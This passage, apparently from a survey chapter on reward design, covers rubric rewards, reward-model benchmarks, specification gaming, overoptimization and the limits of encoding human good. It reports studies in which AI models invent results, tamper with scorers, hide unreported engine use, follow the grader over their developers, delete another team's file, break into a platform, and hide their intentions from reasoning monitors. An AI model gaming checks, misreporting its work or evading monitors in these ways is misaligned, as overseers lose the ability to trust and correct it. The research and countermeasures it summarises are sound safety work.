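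The nurse can fix the first criterion by changing it to "states how many hours to go without food". The second reply then scores 0.5 and the first still scores 0.7. Some systems make such changes automatically during training. In one that Shan and Shao describe, a vague criterion about mathematical accuracy became a requirement that the answer be 144. But a very specific rubric fits only one question, so a person or model has to write a new one for each prompt. The alternative is a fixed list of general principles for all prompts, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI.

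General criteria are hard to apply consistently. Shan and Shao report that model judges agree only moderately with people about qualities such as helpfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.3 to 0.4, even when the rubric describes each level of performance. The same rubric can also start to reward different behavior as training changes the answers or the judge. To detect this, they suggest regularly rescoring a fixed set of answers and checking whether the new scores still correlate with the original ones, though nobody has yet tested how well this works.

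Developers already use rubrics to train large models. DeepSeek reports using them for V4 on tasks that are hard to verify, and GLM-5's developers, also in China, wrote criteria for coherence, creativity and consistency over long conversations. Rubrics can also be combined with other sources of reward. For the speech model Step-Audio-R1.5, rubrics cover content and whether the model remembers earlier instructions, while human-style comparisons cover tone and naturalness. A coding reward could likewise use tests for correctness and a rubric for readability.

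### Measuring a reward model's accuracy

A learned reward model must itself be tested, usually by its ranking accuracy, which is the share of test prompts on which it gives its highest score to the answer that people or a reliable check have marked as best. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first widely used test of this kind. Each prompt had one good and one bad answer, so guessing scored 50 percent.

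*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the test harder by using three wrong answers for most prompts, which lowers the score for guessing to 25 percent. Its 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions such as "answer without the letter u". In a sixth category, prompts have several right answers, such as a request for a color of the rainbow, and the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without scoring red much higher than green. The best model at the time averaged 84.1 percent overall but only 66.3 percent on precise instructions.

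How useful such a score is depends on what the developer does with the reward model. The simplest use of a reward model is to pick the best of several finished answers. Malik and colleagues had each of 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to every question in a set of other tests. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their choices.

The benchmark was much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they had been built from a different starting model than the one in training, or had learned from different kinds of prompts. Among reward models without these mismatches, scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good language models. Malik and her co-authors therefore advise developers to train their own reward model using a top model's recipe, instead of downloading the top model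 itself. Earlier, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between the top models' scores on the first RewardBench and the results of training with them.

This is partly because ranking accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad. By the formula from the partial-credit example, a wrong score for an answer the language model almost never gives has almost no effect, while the same mistake on a common answer can change the direction of the whole training run. Shang and colleagues weighted mistakes by the harm they would do in training. Their measures usually predicted the results better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

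A reward model can also be right for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. On one benchmark, their accuracy correlated at only 0.37 with the results of training, while a score that also required sound reasoning correlated at 0.95. The accuracies all fell between 73 and 76 percent, so they barely distinguished the models.

Developers may also want to know whether the predicted percentages are right. When a well-calibrated reward model gives answers a 73 percent chance of being best, about 73 percent of them are. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that well-calibrated reward models also tend to be accurate, but some models do well on one measure and less well on the other.

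These tests mostly assume that each prompt has the same best answer for everyone. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) instead tests whether a reward model can predict what an individual user prefers. Its ranking of reward models correlated at 0.26 with their ranking at picking the best of several answers, and at 0.37 with their ranking after reinforcement learning. For two older personalized benchmarks, these correlations were at most 0.09 and 0.14, so the new test is better but still a weak guide to which reward model will serve individual users best.

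## Detecting a system that games its score

In 2016 OpenAI trained a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and OpenAI used those points as the reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the system found a lagoon where it could circle and keep knocking over the same three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

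The learning procedure had worked correctly, but OpenAI had wrongly assumed that a high score would mean a good race. DeepMind (2020) traces the fault to reward shaping. The points for targets guide a player around the course, but they don't follow the potential-based formula, so they made circling the best policy.

Researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming when a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Anyone who watches the boat for a few seconds can see the problem, but the score alone looks excellent. To detect gaming, a developer needs evidence besides the number that training maximizes.

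### Goodhart's law and hackable proxies

Goodhart's law, which comes from a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Universities, for example, have turned away their best-qualified applicants to look more selective in rankings.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. A proxy and a true reward are "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If J is the expected return and π and π′ are two policies, this means that

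J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, a robot that cleans the attic scores 1 and a robot that cleans the other two rooms scores 0, although the second robot's work is worth twice as much to the owner, so this proxy is hackable. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner, so this proxy is unhackable.

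The second proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Switching from cleaning the kitchen every day to cleaning the attic on half of all days raises the proxy score from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the value to the owner from 1 to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, when every randomized policy is possible, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives all policies the same value.

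By this test nearly every useful proxy is hackable, so a designer learns little about how dangerous a proxy is from the fact that it fails. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard too restrictive. It also points out that a system that maximizes the negative of the true reward will do badly, but nobody would call that hacking, because the negative was never a reasonable proxy. It therefore defines hacking only for proxies that correlate with the true reward at first. Skalse and colleagues describe their own definition as conservative and leave open whether a system can safely optimize a hackable proxy to a limited extent.

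### Overoptimizing a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far that optimization can go before it does harm. Human judgments were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of people. They used its choices between pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models, optimized a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

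They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Both times the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the drift from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

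Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. With α at 1 and β at 0.25, values chosen only for illustration, the first formula gives these results:

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 1 | 0.74 |
| 150 | about 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | about 3 | 0.75 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers is then hardly better than choosing from six. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

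Simple random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy then has a true score 1 point above average, on average. The proxy overstates how good the answer is, but answers with higher proxy scores are still better on average. For the true score to fall, the noise must have a different form or the proxy must contain systematic errors.

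*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retells OpenAI's explanation of how a systematic scoring mistake led several of its models to keep mentioning goblins. OpenAI had built a reward model for a "nerdy" personality, and it gave higher scores to answers with mischievous creatures in them. Training reinforced the habit, and OpenAI then used some of the resulting answers to train further models.

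In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger proxy models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. The usual penalty on drift raised the proxy score at a given amount of drift but left the gold score unchanged, so its effect was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

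These experiments used GPT-3 models, and their coefficients don't carry over to current systems. The shape of the curve has held up better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods with no separate reward model, such as DPO. Correcting for answer length, a common fix because learned scores tend to favor long answers, did not remove the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines in theory how much drift a developer should allow, given the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

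### Reasoning models that pass the check without doing the task

Once developers began to train models on tasks that a program checks, models often gamed them by satisfying the check without doing the work. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings where a model can do this. In one, a model must summarize several articles, but one file is empty and the check covers only the format of the answers. A model games the task if it invents a summary instead of reporting the empty file. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

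Researchers found that every leading model they tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. To find out whether training was responsible, the researchers compared four pairs of open models from before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. After the training, the rate of gaming was 32 to 170 percent higher. The average increase was 301 percent in coding settings and 43 percent in the others.

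Part of this increase may reflect ability, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. The comparison also can't show whether the models learned to cheat in training and kept doing it, or whether training taught a general style of reasoning that makes loopholes easier to notice. Letting a model reason more had a weaker effect. All six models tested this way gamed their scores more at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error.

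Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, recreated the boat race as a small text grid. They gave each model an observed reward and kept a hidden score for what they actually wanted. GPT-5-mini ended up moving back and forth between two squares instead of completing laps. Its behavior resembled that of the 2016 boat in the lagoon, but the boat had found a better way to score, while GPT-5-mini was stuck. It averaged an observed reward of 9.4, compared with 24.1 for a Qwen model that completed laps.

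The results on another grid are better evidence of gaming. The models took a short route through a forbidden area whether or not a supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on such grids, the observed reward rose but the hidden score did not.

### From cheating to following the grader

In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat in training can change a model's behavior elsewhere. According to Rogero's summary, the model became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a test that used only ordinary conversation would have missed it.

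A model that cheats on a particular test may not have a general tendency to do whatever earns a high score. It could learn one trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without any concept of a grader, the program or model that scores its work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies the general tendency, which it calls reward-seeking. Behavior alone rarely reveals reward-seeking, because a model that follows the grader and a model that follows its developer act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

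To make the grader's preferences conflict with those of OpenAI's leadership, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI wrote thousands of fictional documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while leadership wants honesty. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They then gave both copies a task that required promising a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but that could be completed only by breaking the promise.

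They did this with an early and a late snapshot from the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, which involved falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. The researchers also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of those authorities against each other, the results changed little during training. It is therefore unlikely that the models shifted toward the grader only because later snapshots absorbed documents better.

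The increase was small or uncertain in two of the four main coding tests. The snapshots also came from a training run without safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They still raise a problem for testing, because a model that follows the grader will behave honestly in an honesty test if it expects the grader to reward honesty. Its good result is then weak evidence of how it would behave under a different grader or none.

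### When the instructions are ambiguous

Some apparent cheating may result from a reasonable reading of an unclear request. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model had to play chess against a strong program. The prompt described the task as an evaluation of "your ability to play chess". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 runs, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final report.

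Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model can work out through its own knowledge and reasoning. The definition didn't mention engines. Astra lost all five runs without using an engine. In a later version, Hoang removed the definition and replaced "your ability" with "your own reasoning", and Astra used the engine in one of ten runs.

Five runs is a small sample, and a model that used the engine 45 percent of the time would still produce five clean runs in a row about once in twenty tries. But the drop from 20 out of 20 is far too large to be chance, and it suggests that Astra was not ignoring a rule it had understood. Brendan Long commented on the post that Hoang could try many wordings and see which one worked, while someone using AI for real work has to know beforehand that the model will do what they mean.

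Clearer wording often isn't enough to stop a model from gaming its score. Rogero reproduces a 2025 test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which a model gamed a task in 80 percent of runs. The rate was still 80 percent with "Please do not cheat" added to the prompt, and 95 percent with a request to use only the methods the designer probably intended. In the boat-race grid, Çağatan and Zhao told one Qwen model that its goal was to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, far below the 48 that another Qwen model reached without being told the goal.

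AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intention to deceive. This is sensible when counting cases, because cheating harms a measurement just as much when the model didn't intend to deceive. For example, a chess rating earned with an engine doesn't measure how well the model plays, however the model interpreted the instructions.

### Rates of gaming in late 2026

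The newest models from some companies cheat rarely on at least one broad test. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results that includes a reward-hacking test of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. For example, one agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

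The tracker's own page gives some of the rates below, and InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, and Faisal report the others.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
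| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Both Gemini 4 models did much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is consistent with rapid improvement, though the models may differ in size as well as age. The low rates among the best models are also recent. In June 2026, METR recorded more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

A low cheating rate on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. Astra used an engine in the chess experiment only weeks before Gray Swan's result for GPT-6.2 Astra. Rogero also finds that benchmarks give conflicting results on whether more capable models cheat more, and that some models behave well on standard tasks but cheat on harder versions.

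Gaming can distort the scores that people use to compare models. In June 2026 the coding company Cursor used another model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a popular programming benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63 percent of the successful attempts as cases where Claude had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rogero reports that they were apparently trying to cheat on the test. The incident suggests that a capable agent may act on the scoring system itself, so developers have to secure that system as carefully as anything else the agent could reach.

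### Warning signs

Developers can look for several signs, during training and afterwards:

- **The reward rises and an independent measure doesn't.** This is the pattern in Gao and colleagues' curves. It shows up only if the developer keeps a second measure that training never uses.
- **The score jumps suddenly.** Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which both rewards rose together until the true reward abruptly collapsed. A jump can also be real progress, so somebody has to look at the runs.
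- **The system looks for the scorer.** On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 snapshots searched for or opened grading files in up to a third of runs.
- **The written reasoning discusses the grader.** This happened in 30 to 32 percent of the o3 snapshots' runs on those tests, but 39 to 42 percent ended in an action aimed at the grader. Reading the reasoning would therefore have missed some cases.
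- **Internal activity shows awareness of grading.** Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor that found such signals in about 5 percent of sampled training runs of Claude Opus 4.8, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

Human reviewers and model judges both make mistakes when they count such cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on either by planting known loopholes in ordinary computer tasks, so that a program can record each time a model uses one. This count is reliable for the planted loopholes, but it can't include the use of any others.

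### Countermeasures

The most direct remedy is to repair the reward or the environment. Imagined runs can expose some loopholes before training, and clearer criteria can keep a system from exploiting a rubric's wording. Other loopholes become apparent only when a system exploits them. A repair may also lead to another exploit. When Alibaba's Qwen developers blocked one route to the answers, their agents tried other commands. Anthropic reports that it is fixing and removing training environments that reward misbehavior, and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

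Another approach changes how the model learns. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems that contained a deliberate loophole and measured its true performance on problems without one. In ordinary training, the reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps, but true performance eventually fell to zero.

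The main direction in which training changed the model's parameters shifted much more in runs with reward hacking. Between steps 20 and 80, the similarity of the directions averaged about 0.8 in a clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in a hacking run. This shift could serve as a further warning sign. One countermeasure is to train briefly on clean examples, record the main directions in which the parameters change, and then restrict reinforcement learning to those directions.

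| Training method | Best true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Penalty on large or unstable updates | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Preference for solutions that tolerate small parameter changes | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |

A developer who stopped ordinary training at its best point would have reached 0.505, almost as much as with the new method, so the gain is smaller than it looks in the last column. The new method's advantage is that the developer doesn't have to know when to stop. Deng and colleagues describe the study as preliminary, and it covers one small model and one kind of loophole.

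Changing the prompt can reduce gaming once a model is in use. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models in the empty-file setting that they could skip a task they couldn't solve, gaming fell to 7 percent for Grok 4 and below 3 percent for every other model. Similar permission worked less well in two programming settings where one of the tests was wrong. Explicitly forbidding the exploit brought the rate close to zero in the sales setting, but again had less effect on programming. In real use, a developer often doesn't know which exploit to forbid.

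"Inoculation prompting" means telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable there. The model may still cheat, but it is then following instructions, and Anthropic found that this reduced the spread from cheating to other kinds of misbehavior. Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why it works and have found gaps in the protection.

Developers can also have a second model read the written reasoning and flag signs of cheating. Rogero cites experiments in which lowering the reward whenever the monitor flagged cheating led models to hide their intentions in the written reasoning and continue cheating. This also made the monitor less useful.

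## Encoding human good as a reward function

The simplest proposal for making a very capable AI safe, called direct specification, is to give it a reward function for everything people care about. Someone writes down human good as a function U, which gives every possible future a number, and builds a machine that chooses the policy with the highest expected U. The clinic's booking program uses the same method, but U has to cover all of human life, and the machine may be much better than the booking program at maximizing its function.

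Direct specification is the baseline in AI safety partly because the standard tools already require a reward or cost function, so the obvious way to get good behavior is to supply a good one. Researchers also tend to define other proposals by how they change direct specification, for example by making the machine uncertain about U, limiting how hard it maximizes, or letting people replace U later.

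### From Wiener to Russell

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that a machine can achieve the goal it was given and still harm the people it was built to serve. At the time, the best learning programs played checkers. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the nation.

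Wiener was most worried about machines that act too fast and irrevocably for people to step in. He wrote that we should be sure the purpose we give such a machine is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". A bad purpose does much less harm in a machine that people can watch and stop.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the risks of superhuman AI, often met people who thought they had found a simple function that would make such an AI safe. *Fake Utility Functions* (Yudkowsky, 2007) discusses one who wanted the AI to maximize "complexity". When asked about a mother's love for her child, this person answers that the AI would encourage the relationship because it is complex. Yudkowsky replies that the AI would go on to look for anything more complex. He objects only to short functions, since a function can have any number of terms. He compares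 fitting human morality into a simple function to compressing a large computer file into 10 bits.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how a programmer would write even one of the terms. He points out that programming languages have no built-in term for happiness. Defining it as the enjoyment of human potential only replaces one human concept with others, and the definition must ultimately be written in mathematical operations and memory addresses. *Superintelligence 20*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists this approach, "explicit representation", as one of five ways to give an AI values. The others include artificial selection and having the machine acquire values through experience, as people do. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had proposed a full solution "even in principle".

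The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought Bostrom had exaggerated the difficulty of encoding human good. He argued that vision is also hard to reduce to memory addresses, yet Bostrom assumed that AI would learn to see. Davis added that a machine clever enough to manipulate people would need to understand what they consider moral. He suggested choosing a group of admirable people who are dead, so that the machine can't change their minds, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

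Davis was largely right about machine understanding, since today's language models can usually predict whether people would object to a plan. Developers already use such judgments as rewards when they train with rubrics. This removes much of the difficulty Bostrom raised about definitions. But a reward function based on a language model's judgments is still a learned score, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments, optimizing too far against a learned score lowered the true score.

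In *If We Succeed* (2022), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says that AI has worked within a "standard model" of systems that optimize "a fixed, known objective". He expects this model to become harder to defend in real applications because people can't specify objectives completely and correctly. He proposes making the machine uncertain about the objective. If people could specify the objective perfectly, he notes, his proposal would reduce to the standard model "as a special case".

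### Leaving something out

Suppose human good depends on spending on health (a), schools (b) and clean air (c), with a total budget of 9. The true score is √a + √b + √c. The square roots mean that each extra unit of spending does less good than the one before, so equal shares are best. A designer forgets clean air and writes the reward function as √a + √b.

| Spending on c | Spending on a and on b | Measured score | True score |
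|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 each | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 2 | 3.5 each | 3.74 | 5.16 |
| 1 | 4 each | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 0 | 4.5 each | 4.24 | 4.24 |

A machine that maximizes the measured score spends nothing on clean air. This raises the measured score from 3.46 to 4.24 but lowers the true score from 5.20 to 4.24. Most of the loss comes late, since taking the first unit from clean air lowers the true score by 0.04 and taking the last lowers it by 0.76. Someone who checked only the early results would see a clear improvement and hardly any harm.

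*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses the example of a service that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true score is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers measure only revenue and engagement. If these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, the total is 16. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls back to 16 and ends at about 14.1, with nothing left for diversity or well-being. Leaving something out of the measured score can therefore look harmless, or even helpful, for some time.

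Their theorem says that a machine maximizing an incomplete function eventually pushes the true score below any level you care to name. It relies on several assumptions:

- People want more of every attribute, and the function rises with every attribute it includes.
- The function leaves out at least one attribute.
- Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes.
- Changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level u, the possible states with a true score of at least u form a closed and bounded set.)
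- Some omitted attribute can get bad enough before it reaches its minimum.
- The machine keeps the same function and goes on until the measured score is as high as it can get.

The spending example shows the idea of the proof. Among all budgets with a true score of at least 5, the one with the highest measured score is in the row where c is 1. From there, the machine can still take 0.1 from clean air and divide it between the other two. This raises the measured score from 4.00 to 4.02 and lowers the true score to 4.97, so the machine's final budget must have a true score below 5. The same step works at any level, as long as c can fall further.

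With square roots, the true score stops falling at 4.24 because c can't go below 0. If the true score is instead ln a + ln b + ln c, it has no such floor. Equal shares give 3.30, but cutting c to 0.001 gives about −3.9, and the score keeps falling as c gets closer to zero.

The model makes the pessimistic assumption that attributes affect each other only through shared resources. In reality, a measured outcome often depends on an unmeasured one. For example, a school can't raise exam results for long if polluted air keeps its students at home. Such links limit how much a machine can gain by neglecting something, but nobody can count on them to protect everything that matters.

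Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes remove the danger in their model. Both give up part of direct specification. The first is to hold every unmentioned attribute at its present level, so that c stays at 3, which requires the machine to protect things that nobody listed. The second is for people to keep replacing the function with one that covers whatever matters most at the moment. This works only if the machine uses resources efficiently, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and leaves them free to change its function.

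A reward function that mentions everything could still score each outcome slightly wrong. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies functions that score outcomes regardless of how the machine brought them about. In one example, a coding agent manages the software of an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. The score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. A designer can repair any one fault like this after spotting it, but can't list all of them in advance.

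Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the true function the written one must contain:

bits of information ≥ K / p.

Here p is the chance that a capable machine could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The theorem uses the outcome with the highest chance. K is larger when a machine with an arbitrary goal is less likely to do well. The designer needs to identify more than one safe outcome, because any one of them may be impossible. If only one outcome in a million is possible, the designer needs about a million alternatives.

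How bad this is depends on K. Suppose a score of 0.5 counts as safe and a machine with an arbitrary goal would score about 0.001. K is then about 4 bits, and with p at one in a million the function needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues get prohibitively large numbers because they suppose that describing a single safe future for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of futures.

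The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Human values don't fit this assumption, since someone who objects to a blackout in one city will object to one in another. An extension lets groups of similar outcomes share a value, but the groups are still independent of one another. Marklund and colleagues doubt that better generalization would help enough, and they leave other forms of it to future work. I think their result is best read as a warning about functions that generalize poorly.

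They also show that a flawed function can be useful if the machine doesn't optimize it too hard. In their model, a machine that acts at random is useless but safe, a moderately capable one can do better, and a very capable one causes a catastrophe.

### Values that don't form one ordering

A function ranks every future in a single order, from worst to best. The axioms for a reward already exclude goals whose rankings are circular or incomplete. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue that human values differ from such an order in a more fundamental way. They criticize a "preferentist" approach, which they say dominates the field. Among other things, it assumes that people roughly maximize the satisfaction of their preferences and that rationality means maximizing expected utility.

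*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that preferences aren't basic, because people form them from values and reasons. Suppose two doctors both want a hospital to publish its error rates, one because she values honesty and the other because he hopes to embarrass a colleague. A function fitted to their choices treats them alike, and it gives no basis for predicting what either would want if publishing the rates embarrassed nobody. The paper adds that current training methods treat preferences as if they were uniform and never changed.

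*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who compare answers for training data usually have to pick one, even when they can't rank the two. The data doesn't record that they couldn't, so a fully rational person appears to make mistakes. Someone torn between law and music might pick each half the time. A reward model would then score the two careers equally and rank either one higher if it came with a $10 bonus, even if the person would still be torn.

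As long as people's clear judgments don't go in a circle, a designer can score any finite list of options without reversing any of those judgments, even if people can't rank some of the options against each other. Suppose a city's residents can't rank a concert hall against a nature reserve, but think either is better than a parking lot. Scores of 10 for the hall, 9 for the reserve and 1 for the parking lot are consistent with every judgment they are sure of. A machine that maximizes these scores will never build the parking lot if it could build one of the others.

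The reply shows that a function can avoid clear mistakes without capturing everything about human values. But the designer chose the scores arbitrarily, 10 for a concert hall and 9 for a reserve, and the machine acts on the difference every time. If it plans twenty cities, it gives all of them a concert hall instead of a reserve, although nobody thought concert halls were better. Circular judgments are a worse problem, because no function can fit them until the designer overrules some of them.

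### Whose good counts

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) compares a badly specified objective to what economists call a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a shop owner, delegates work to an agent, such as a manager, who may not act in the owner's interest. Specifying a reward function directly also requires choosing a principal. The clinic's principal could be the patients, the staff or the owner, and each would write a different function. If the function is meant to cover all of humanity, every choice of principal either leaves someone out or combines people who disagree.

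The usual way to combine the well-being of different people is to give each person a score and add up the scores, perhaps with weights. This has the same form as utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. Adding the scores allows gains to some people to make up for losses to others. If a plan gives 1,000 people one point each and takes 900 points from one other person, the total rises by 100 and the machine carries out the plan. Many people would say that this wrongs the person who loses the 900 points.

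Adding scores also requires a common scale. Suppose Ana gives a park 10 and a library 0, while Ben gives the park 0 and the library 8. The park wins by 10 to 8. Doubling Ben's scores doesn't change his preferences, but the library then wins by 16 to 10. Their choices can't show which scale is right.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, ask what would happen if an all-powerful, literal-minded genie enforced a moral theory everywhere. If the theory requires maximizing pleasure, the genie fills the universe with tiny minds that repeat the most pleasant possible experience. If it requires minimizing suffering, the genie painlessly kills everyone. If it requires satisfying human desires, the genie may rewire people's brains so that they want only to lie on the ground. This is easier than satisfying their present desires, which are inconsistent and often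 conflict with other people's.

These thought experiments can't prove that every function would end so badly, but they show that theories that seem reasonable in ordinary life can lead to something horrible when a machine has many more options than people do. Muehlhauser and Helm still recommended looking at theories based on what people would want under ideal conditions.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that society's score must be a weighted sum of individual scores if the preferences of society and of every person satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and if society is indifferent between two options whenever every person is. Anyone who rejects the sum has to reject one of these conditions. However, the theorem doesn't determine the weights.

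A designer can also make the sum less harsh on people who are badly off by adding the square roots of people's well-being. Two people at 9 and 1 then score 3 + 1 = 4, the same as two people at 4 each, even though the first pair has more well-being in total. Enough small gains can still outweigh one person's ruin, so firmly protecting individuals requires a separate constraint.

Developers who avoid writing an explicit function still decide whose good counts. A company does this when it trains a chatbot on its customers' ratings, and the low-income students who needed to hear about the Pell Grant lost out even though no one chose their weight. With an explicit function, critics can at least see which weights to dispute.

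### Penalties for being caught

A designer can add a penalty for lying, but the program that calculates the reward can apply it only when it detects a lie. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for being caught. Suppose a lie earns the system 2 points more than the truth, and the system keeps those points even if it is caught. The table shows the average gain from lying after the penalty is subtracted.

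| Chance of being caught | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3 | −48 |
| 10% | +1 | −8 |
| 1% | +1.9 | +1 |

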